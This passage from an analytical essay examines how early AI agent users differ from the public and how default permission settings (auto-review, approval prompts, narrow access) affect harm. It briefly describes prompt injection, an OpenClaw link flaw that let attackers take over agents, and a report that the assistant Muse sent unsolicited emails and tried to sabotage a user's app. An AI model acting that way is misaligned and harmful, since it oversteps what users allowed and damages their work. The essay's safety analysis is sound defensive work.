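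|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of output tokens across both products | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Active users of either product who used Codex | Almost all | 17.3% | Under 1% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used a skill in a week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

Fewer than 1% of individual users produced the 16.5% in the top row, so a small group of heavy users accounted for most of Codex's work even outside the company. Inside the company, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, which requires several agents running at once and is too much for one person to check every action.

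OpenAI's staff can use Codex without limit, and they get training and tips from coworkers. Johnston and colleagues say these workers don't represent typical organisations today, but may show how people will use agents once adopting them becomes easy. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's own usage in late 2025 looked much like that of outside organisations in mid-2026. Its legal and recruiting staff barely used Codex in January 2026, but Codex produced about 20% of their output tokens by early April and about 75% within another month.

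OpenAI staff may therefore be a reasonable guide to how much other people will eventually use agents. They are probably a worse guide to accidents, because a recruiter there can ask the people who built Codex why it is behaving strangely, while a recruiter elsewhere may have nobody to ask. The study didn't measure accidents or what access people granted.

Anthropic's staff also use unusual settings. Auto mode is the default for all Claude Code use there, and two employees told Willison that "almost every single person uses auto mode". Staff sessions therefore provide little evidence about what happens when people approve each action themselves or switch the checks off.

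### Which differences matter

To predict how newcomers will fare, developers need to know which user characteristics affect results. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions suggests that knowledge of the subject matters more than occupation. A model was able to infer users' occupations in about 70% of sessions. Software and data workers were the largest group, and managers, salespeople and lawyers were among the fastest-growing groups outside software.

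The model also classified each session by whether it had succeeded and whether there was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. About 30% of sessions by people in software occupations met both criteria, compared with about 26% of everyone else's. The gap between novices and other users was much larger.

| User's apparent expertise at the task | Verified success | At least partial success | Troubled sessions abandoned |
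|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% | 19% |
| Intermediate or above | 28–33% | 91–92% | 5–7% |

These rates compare people doing similar work in the same month. Expertise here means knowledge of the task rather than of programming. An accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if she could say exactly which rules a reconciliation script must follow and spot the case it got wrong.

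A pilot with the right mix of occupations could still mislead its developer if it included too few novices. Novices who abandon sessions may also stop using the agent, which would make the remaining users look more capable. The study doesn't report whether those novices came back.

Failing at a task is different from causing harm, and novices could have fewer accidents than experts or more. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert's. If every action were equally dangerous, an expert's prompt would carry 2.4 times the risk of a novice's, and incidents per prompt would fall as novices joined. But novices may be slower to see that an action is wrong. The study can't settle this, because the model judged outcomes from transcripts alone. A session could count as a success even if the user discovered a missing file a week later. Anthropic also left out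 non-interactive sessions, which it says are a substantial share of use and in which nobody may be there to stop a mistake.

The way people delegate work changes too. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that people in countries with little use of Claude were more likely to hand over whole tasks than people in countries with heavy use, even after adjusting for the kinds of task. One explanation it offers is that early adopters delegate more. A developer who relied on that explanation would have expected delegation to fall as more people joined. But between the winter of 2024–25 and August 2025, while Claude's user base was broadening, the share of conversations in which people handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39%. Better models or growing confidence may have outweighed any effect of newcomers. These were mostly chatbot conversations,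 so they are limited evidence about agents.

### Reweighting a pilot

A developer that knows how its early users differ from the public can reweight its results, much as Goodall corrected Tesla's crash rates for the mix of roads. It weights each group's incident rate by that group's expected share of the public. For example, it might combine a rate of 0.5 harmful sessions per 1,000 among software developers with a rate of 2 per 1,000 among office workers.

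| | Sessions by software developers | Sessions by office workers | Harm per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 90% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Public | 30% | 70% | 1.55 |

The reweighted figure is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.55,

more than twice the rate in the pilot.

The calculation is simple, but its result now depends mostly on the group with the least data. If the pilot had 10,000 sessions, office workers ran only 1,000 of them and had two incidents. The 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 incidents per 1,000 sessions. The public rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.3 to 5 per 1,000, even if the rate for software developers were known exactly.

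With 50 incidents in 25,000 office sessions, the range for the public would narrow to between about 1.2 and 2.0. A pilot would need 250,000 sessions to include that many office sessions if office workers ran a tenth of them, but 50,000 if they ran half, so choosing the right testers can greatly reduce the testing needed.

Reweighting also assumes that office workers in the pilot resemble those outside it. Volunteers may be unusually good with computers, or unusually relaxed about their mail. Suppose the office workers who didn't volunteer ran nearly all the office sessions after release. The public rate would be about 2.95 per 1,000 sessions if they caused harm in 4 per 1,000, and about 0.85 if they caused harm in 1. Reweighting can't account for a group missing from the pilot, such as solicitors with client files, because there is no rate to reweight.

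### An energy programme that did best at the start

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, tested whether corrections like this work. The company Opower mails households reports that compare their energy use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. Electricity companies across the United States had tested the reports in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the results of the other 101.

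Households in the first ten trials cut their electricity use by about 1.7%, while the average in the later trials was 1.26%. Allcott tried two ways of adjusting the early results for differences between households, such as home size. Reweighting overestimated the later savings by 0.41 percentage points, hardly better than no adjustment. The other method assumed that savings changed in a straight line with each characteristic, and it overestimated them by 0.66 points. It did worse mainly because electric heating was associated with larger savings in the early trials and was more common at the later sites. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

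The adjustments failed partly because they covered households but not the companies that served them. Companies in richer and more environmentalist areas tended to join early, and their customers responded more strongly. Many companies also began with their heaviest electricity users, who had more to save, before extending the programme to others. Of the 101 later sites, 61 fell outside the range of the first ten in characteristics such as size and ownership. But these company-level differences explained just under a third of the decline over time. An earlier study of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb fit the same pattern, with an effect three to six times as large as in Opower's first ten programmes.

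For agents, the equivalent of an electricity company might be an employer. A firm that volunteers for a pilot may have good backups and a helpful security team, which wouldn't appear in data about its employees' jobs or experience. Even after adjusting for those employee characteristics, the same agent would look safer in the pilot than in a firm without backups.

Allcott also describes how trials of an operation on a neck artery admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials found the operation fairly effective, its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. An agent tested by skilled people might also cause more harm after its release. It could cause less if the pilot attracted people who connect everything they own to it. Opower's results show how large and persistent the error can be, but not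 its direction for agents.

### The case for releasing early

Defenders of early release can still argue that real use reveals failures that tests miss. Anthropic argued that internal testing couldn't reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. Attackers also keep inventing new methods, so a developer that waited until it had tested everything would never release its agent. Other companies were already releasing browser agents, which made learning how to protect them more urgent.

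Enthusiasts are especially useful for finding rare failures because they use agents so much. If a failure happens in one session in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Twenty employees running five sessions a day each would take 300 days, while 1,000 enthusiasts running sessions at the same rate would take six. The enthusiasts would also try combinations of websites and plug-ins that the employees hadn't thought of.

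A pilot can teach a developer a lot about what to repair but little about how safe the public will be. One clear example is enough to start fixing a bug, even if the person who found it wasn't a typical user. Estimating how often a failure will happen is much harder, because the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the pilot's users represent the public.

However, enthusiasts can only find failures that arise from how they use the agent. Yue's toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so more weeks of testing on it wouldn't have revealed the problem. The pilot advised testers to avoid legal and medical sites, which made failures there less likely to be found. Relaxing that advice would have exposed testers, and the clients and patients whose records they handle, to an agent with known weaknesses.

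The browser agent became much harder to attack. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a library of attacks used to train new models, drawn from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. On the company's current test, 16.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the best protections of November 2025. With the newer protections, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. But both the models and the protections changed, and real use was only one of three sources of attacks, so these figures don't show how much the pilot contributed.

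### Getting better evidence

A developer could randomly start half of its new users on manual approval and half on automated review, then compare the harm in the two groups. This would address the problem that people choose their own settings. The developer should count people in their original group even if they change the setting, because moving them would bring self-selection back. Anthropic introduced its new default plan by plan, so the earliest accounts to get it differ from the later ones. Delaying such a change for a random half of the accounts on each plan would give a fairer comparison.

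If harm occurs in 1 per 1,000 sessions in one half and 0.5 per 1,000 in the other, the developer would need about 47,000 sessions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if some users contributed many similar sessions. A company that can study 400,000 sessions has enough data. It would have to look for harm in all the sessions or a random sample, whereas Anthropic compared sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. It also shouldn't assign anyone to bypass mode on a live mailbox, so some of the riskiest choices will remain hard to study.

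Randomising settings doesn't make the participants typical. Opower's trials were all randomised, and each gave a fair estimate for the households in it, but predictions for later sites based on the early trials were still misleading. Allcott suggests sampling sites at random from the whole target population, or trying harder to recruit reluctant partners.

An agent developer could invite a random sample of customers who have never switched the agent on. It could pay them, let them choose their own permissions, and offer to collect only counts of actions and accidents, not the contents of their sessions. It could then compare people who accepted immediately with those who needed three invitations. If the more reluctant group allowed the agent much less, people who never accepted might have allowed less still.

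Paying cautious people to try an agent may change what they do. Someone who would never connect her email account might connect a spare one to earn the fee, which would reveal little about how she would treat her main one. Her choices would be more informative if the developer paid her the same amount whether or not she granted any access.

The easiest improvement is for developers to publish the numbers of users, sessions and actions behind each rate, broken down by permission setting and by what the agent could access. An average across users can also differ greatly from a share of total usage. Among organisational users in the Codex study, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their output tokens with Codex, but engineers as a group produced 88.3% of theirs with it, because those who used Codex used it so heavily. Publishing only one of these figures could badly mislead readers about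 how typical engineers work.

Developers should also report how many people they invited, how many left, and how much use they excluded. Microsoft's study of coding agents could compare adopters with everyone else because it started from a full list of eligible engineers. A count helps even when a developer can't examine the excluded use. Suppose a developer publishes a rate of 1 incident per 1,000 sessions, based on the 70% of sessions whose users share data. If the rate in the other 30% is between 0 and 3 per 1,000, the overall rate is between 0.7 and 1.6. People outside the company can calculate that range only if they know that 30% of sessions were excluded.

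## What should agents be allowed to do by default?

Developers have to choose an agent's default settings before they know much about its users. Early users can often correct a bad choice, because enthusiasts change settings to get more done and security-minded users change them to limit the damage an agent can do. Many later users will probably never open the settings page, so their agents will keep the default level of access.

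The default matters more for later users, who are more likely to keep it. In an invented example, people who choose their own settings have 2 accidents per 10,000 sessions whatever the default is, while people who keep the default have 1 if it is strict and 10 if it is loose.

| | Share who keep the default | Accidents per 10,000 sessions with a strict default | Accidents per 10,000 sessions with a loose default |
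|---|---|---|---|
| Early users | 40% | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Later users | 90% | 1.1 | 9.2 |

The loose default causes 3.6 extra accidents per 10,000 sessions among early users and 8.1 among later ones. A developer that compared the two defaults in a pilot with early users would underestimate the difference after release by more than half.

### How strongly do people stick to defaults?

The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries where people had to register as donors with countries where everyone counted as a donor unless they objected. In the four opt-in countries, 4% to 28% of people counted as donors, compared with 86% to almost 100% in the opt-out countries.

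Some of that gap exists because people had to fill out forms, make phone calls or send letters to change the default. Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people, who could change their answer with one click. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default.

The default made much less difference to how many people donated. After accounting for transplant facilities, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) also concludes that presumed consent is only one factor among many. Similarly, an agent's default permissions affect what it may do more than what it does. Someone who only asks their assistant about the weather faces little risk from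 its own mistakes, even if it can send mail, but an attacker could still use that permission through prompt injection.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The effect varied a great deal. It was clearly positive in 46 datasets, unclear in ten and clearly negative in two. Defaults had a larger effect in consumer choices, and when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

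Both conditions seem likely to hold for agents. The company that built an agent knows more about it than a new user does, so the user may reasonably take the company's default as advice. But the researchers finished collecting studies in May 2017, before agents of this kind existed, so the 27 points are only a rough guide.

In *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), White and colleagues found that defaults had more influence when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. Someone who installs an assistant while waiting for a train will probably accept its default settings, while someone who spends an evening setting up an agent on a spare computer probably won't.

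Many Claude Code users moved away from their old default. According to Anthropic, half of active command-line users had written allow rules for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these people were probably comfortable with settings files, and every prompt reminded them that they could change something. Under a loose default, a user whose agent never asks for permission may not learn that she could restrict it until something goes wrong, so users may well keep loose defaults longer than strict ones.

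### Claude Code's new default

Anthropic had called the old default "purposefully conservative". On 14 August 2026, the company made auto mode, its automated review, the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. People who had already set a different default could get a one-time offer to switch, and nothing changed for anyone who had pinned a default in their settings.

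Anthropic at first kept auto mode optional for enterprises and for customers who use Claude through the programming interface or a cloud provider, to give their administrators time to evaluate the change. On 19 September, it largely stopped charging these customers extra for auto mode's review. By early December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed auto mode as the default for sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, starting with Claude Code version 2.1.283. This default applies to enterprises that have updated, unless their administrators have chosen something else.

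Anthropic also announced in October that, from the following week, most Claude apps would start new sessions in auto mode on individual and team plans. So the change now affects people who have never written code and may not know what a permission mode is.

Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, had turned on auto mode months earlier and liked it, but he saw making it the default as a different matter because "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, warns that teams may have updated without realising that the agent no longer stops to ask, though he doesn't say how many.

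The switch also affected some people who had thought about their permissions. A security-minded user who was happy with approval prompts had no reason to select them, because they were already the default. In the software's records, she looked the same as someone who had never opened the settings. Anthropic showed both users a notice, but a user in a hurry could easily dismiss it.

Anthropic could have avoided this by making everyone choose, with neither option preselected, but it would still have needed a default for people who couldn't decide. Virginia requires people to make a choice about organ donation, and Johnson and Goldstein note that about 24% of the first million people asked said they were undecided.

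Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, handled its existing users differently. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that automated review is the default for new users, while existing users have to turn it on. This way, nobody's settings change without their knowledge, but an existing user who lets her agent run anything will keep doing so unless she turns review on, and she may be the person who would benefit most from it.

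Cursor's reviewer checks only a small share of actions, because allow rules or a sandbox cover many commands. It can open files before deciding, so it can check what a Python script does as well as the command that starts it. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. These figures show that the reviewer rarely disrupts users' work, but they don't measure how much harm it prevents.

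OpenAI's Codex also has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. All three coding agents therefore offer an option between approving every action and turning the checks off.

### When the default is loose

OpenClaw took nearly the opposite approach. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) argue in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that it combined high privileges with too little protection. One OpenClaw user on Reddit advised turning on sandbox mode after installation, which suggests that it was off by default.

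OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 also had a serious flaw. If a user clicked a specially written link, OpenClaw connected to an address in the link without asking and sent it an authentication token. Whoever controlled that address could then take over the agent and run programs on the user's computer. Approval prompts for the agent's actions would not have helped, because the connection happened outside the agent's ordinary requests. A container could have limited the damage, but only for users who had set one up.

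Zheng and colleagues also cite a March 2026 investigation by the security journalist Brian Krebs, who found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The panels exposed configuration files containing keys and tokens for other services. We can't tell what share of users were exposed, because the finding doesn't include a count of installations. OpenClaw had over 250,000 stars on GitHub within four months, but a star is a kind of bookmark that people can add without installing the software.

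The count also doesn't show whether owners opened the panels on purpose. Some may have, perhaps to reach their agent from a phone. Even a security-minded user could have opened one by accident. If she rents a server to keep the agent away from her own files, she may put its control panel on a machine that strangers can reach.

Advice on safer settings mostly helps the people who need it least. According to Zheng and colleagues, non-technical users may not know about a risk, may not know what to do about it, or may be unable to carry out the steps. Their remedy is an add-on that checks an installation and guides the owner through repairs. But owners still have to hear about the add-on and install it, whereas a safe default protects them even if they have never heard of the risk.

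A loose default has some merit in the early months of an experimental tool, because people who can isolate an agent themselves don't need the developer to do it and can try ambitious tasks at once. But the default stays the same when people without those skills arrive. OpenClaw became popular within months, so a tool that had mostly suited tinkerers soon reached people who couldn't fix its settings.

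### What approving everything costs

Strict defaults have a drawback too, because they take up users' time. Suppose an agent asks for approval 10,000 times in a year, and one of those requests is for a dangerous action. If its user spends three seconds on each request, she would spend 8.3 hours that year on approvals.

If she used automated review instead, it would have an 89% chance of blocking the dangerous action, going by Anthropic's test. Suppose she never makes a mistake, so approving everything herself would raise that chance to 100%. The extra 11 percentage points are worth her time only if

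0.11 × *L* > 8.3 hours,

where *L* is the loss from the dangerous action. *L* has to exceed about 76 hours of work.

| What changes | Loss at which perfect manual review breaks even |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76 hours |
| Ten dangerous actions instead of one | 7.6 hours each |
| Automated review catches 99% | 833 hours |
| Automated review catches 50% | 17 hours |
| She keeps automated review and also checks 100 actions, including the dangerous one | 45 minutes |

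A person who spends three seconds on each request will miss some dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A user who reviews that poorly is worse off if she switches from automated review to prompts, because she spends 8.3 hours answering them and lets more dangerous actions through. This is true however large the potential loss is, since a larger loss only makes the missed actions more damaging.

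Automated review also takes up some of the user's time when it blocks harmless actions. Cursor's reviewer blocks 4% of the actions it sees, and at that rate, automated review would block 400 of the 10,000. The agent can often find another way by itself. If one block in ten took a minute of the user's time, she would lose 40 minutes a year, which lowers the 76 hours to about 75.

The bottom row of the table shows why someone with a lot at stake may still want prompts. In Claude Code, ask rules still produce a prompt in auto mode, so she could set one for commands that touch her company's live database and leave the rest of the 10,000 actions to the automated reviewer. If that rule produced 100 prompts a year, she could spend 30 seconds on each, or 50 minutes a year. If she caught half of the dangerous actions that the reviewer missed, the rule would be worthwhile for losses above about 15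 hours.

That figure depends heavily on how well she reads. In Anthropic's test, people refused only about 5% of the commands that auto mode had missed. At that rate, the loss would have to exceed about 150 hours. The rule also has to match the dangerous command, and it may not if the command is inside a script.

A solicitor may know things the automated reviewer doesn't, such as that a folder holds the only copy of a client's records, or that a customer has asked for no more emails. Her employer may also want a named person to approve certain changes. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If she could lose 2,000 hours of work, it makes sense for her to check all 10,000 actions in addition to automated review. Checking them would take 8.3 hours, and catching half of what the reviewer missed would save her 110 hours on average.

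### Assistants for people who aren't programmers

In September 2026, personal assistants that work with people's everyday accounts began reaching the general public. The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) names Meta's Muse, an assistant from the start-up Instinct, and Rene, which runs through Apple's iMessage. Muse quickly climbed to the top of Apple's App Store. The article also reports that, at least once, Muse sent unsolicited emails and tried to sabotage an app its user was building.

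Defaults are harder to get right for these assistants than for coding agents, because most users have no security team and a mistake can affect their mail, money and friends. Developers could choose among at least four defaults.

#### Asking every time

An assistant could ask before each action, which suits people who use it lightly. Someone whose assistant takes three actions a day spends less than an hour a year answering prompts, and may read them properly because there are so few. Yan's participants, who also had no software background, blocked about 60% of overreach when they approved each action.

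*Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by Okta, a company that sells login and access systems. Only 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI make decisions and act for them, but for most uses, more than half were willing if they could approve or undo an action. Early adopters were more comfortable handing over decisions than people who adopt technology later. The people least likely to change a default may therefore also want a stricter one.

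But if the assistant proves useful, three actions a day could become a hundred, and answering the prompts would take the user 30 hours a year. Anthropic similarly argues that in coding, checking every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Ma and colleagues found that people posting about OpenClaw were usually satisfied when they described what the agent delivered, but mostly dissatisfied when they described supervising it. Users who tire of prompts may switch them off altogether, so a strict default could leave them with no protection.

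The survey combined approving an action with undoing it, but approval takes a user's time on every action, while an undo button takes time only when something has gone wrong. If an assistant waited ten minutes before sending each email, the user could cancel an occasional mistake without approving the rest, as long as she looked at the emails before they were sent.

#### Letting a model review each action

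Automated review gives the same protection to someone who has never thought about security as to someone who thinks about it all the time. It doesn't get worse with repetition, and it scales from three actions a day to a hundred. It is probably a large improvement for people who would otherwise approve prompts without reading them.

The evidence comes from coding, though, where a dangerous command often looks dangerous. In private life, harm can depend on facts that only the user knows. If she asks her assistant to tell Anna about the test results and it picks the wrong Anna, the message may look ordinary to a reviewer. Because everyone has the same reviewer, its mistakes could also repeat across millions of accounts, whereas people don't all miss the same things.

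#### Predicting what each person wants

A model could instead set each person's permissions by predicting what they would choose. This would help most where people disagree, as participants in Wu and colleagues' study did about sharing account credentials.

Newcomers rely on defaults most, but they haven't yet made the choices that Wu and colleagues' program needed to make accurate predictions. A program that learns from people's decisions can also copy their mistakes, such as sharing data that a task doesn't need. It would be safer to use predictions to tighten permissions or determine when to ask the user, but never to grant new access without asking.

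Until a developer can reliably predict which users would give an assistant access, it can compare the harm of withholding access that users would grant with the harm of taking access that they would refuse. Johnson and Goldstein pointed out the same two errors in organ donation. Suppose 50 of 100 new users would share a password. If the assistant has no access by default, those 50 each spend a minute granting it, or 50 minutes in total. If it has access by default, the other 50 each spend at least half an hour changing their password, or at least 25 hours in total.

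Music history, by contrast, is better shared by default. If 98 of the 100 users would share it and the other two would each spend ten minutes removing it, withholding it takes up 98 minutes of users' time, one for each person who has to turn sharing on, while sharing it takes up 20. The best default can therefore be loose for one kind of data and strict for another, even in the same assistant.

#### Starting narrow

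Joe Sullivan, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, advises early adopters to "start narrow" and give an agent more access as they come to trust it. The News International reports that he booked a rental car through an agent without giving it access to his account with the rental company. Sullivan sits on the board of an agent security company, so he has an interest in the subject, but following his advice doesn't require buying anything.

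Unlike the other three defaults, narrow access limits the damage an accident can do even if the user isn't paying attention, the reviewer misses the problem or a prediction is wrong. People also tend to keep default settings, which in this case helps protect them.

Narrow default access makes an assistant less useful. It can't tidy an inbox that it can't change, and a user may switch to a rival that does more on the first evening. An invented example shows how much usefulness is worth giving up. An assistant takes 3,000 actions a year and has a 10% chance of attempting one dangerous action. An accident wastes 100 hours with broad access and ten with narrow access. The user catches 60% of dangerous actions if she has to approve every action, while automated review catches 89%. With narrow access, she spends 12 minutes a year granting extra permissions.

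| Default | User's time each year | Expected loss each year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad access, asks every time | 2.5 hours | 4.0 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Broad access, automated review | None | 1.1 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Narrow access, no review | 0.2 hours | 1.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Narrow access, automated review | 0.2 hours | 0.1 hours | 0.3 hours |

Narrow access with automated review has the lowest total, but it is only about 47 minutes a year lower than broad access with automated review. A user who would lose more than 47 minutes' worth of help a year by starting with narrow access is better off with broad access. If accidents were ten times as harmful, the advantage of narrow access would grow to nearly ten hours a year. These totals leave out harm to other people, and that harm strengthens the case for starting with narrow access when an assistant can read or send mail.

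Narrow access with automated review seems the best starting default for a mass-market assistant, with prompts only for payments, permanent deletions and messages to new recipients. The strongest reason is that nobody yet knows how often these assistants cause serious harm in ordinary people's accounts. The developer can easily widen access later if accidents prove rare and minor, but narrowing it after accidents prove common would be too late for users who had already lost things they can't get back.

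Narrow default access protects people only if they don't then grant everything at once. An assistant that asks for mail, contacts, files and a payment card during set-up is asking when users know least about it and are probably in a hurry. It could instead ask for each kind of access when a task first needs it, and explain what the task is. Pogorelec also describes credentials that expire when a task ends or after a set period. An assistant that books one holiday would then lose access to the user's card afterwards, without the user having to remove it.
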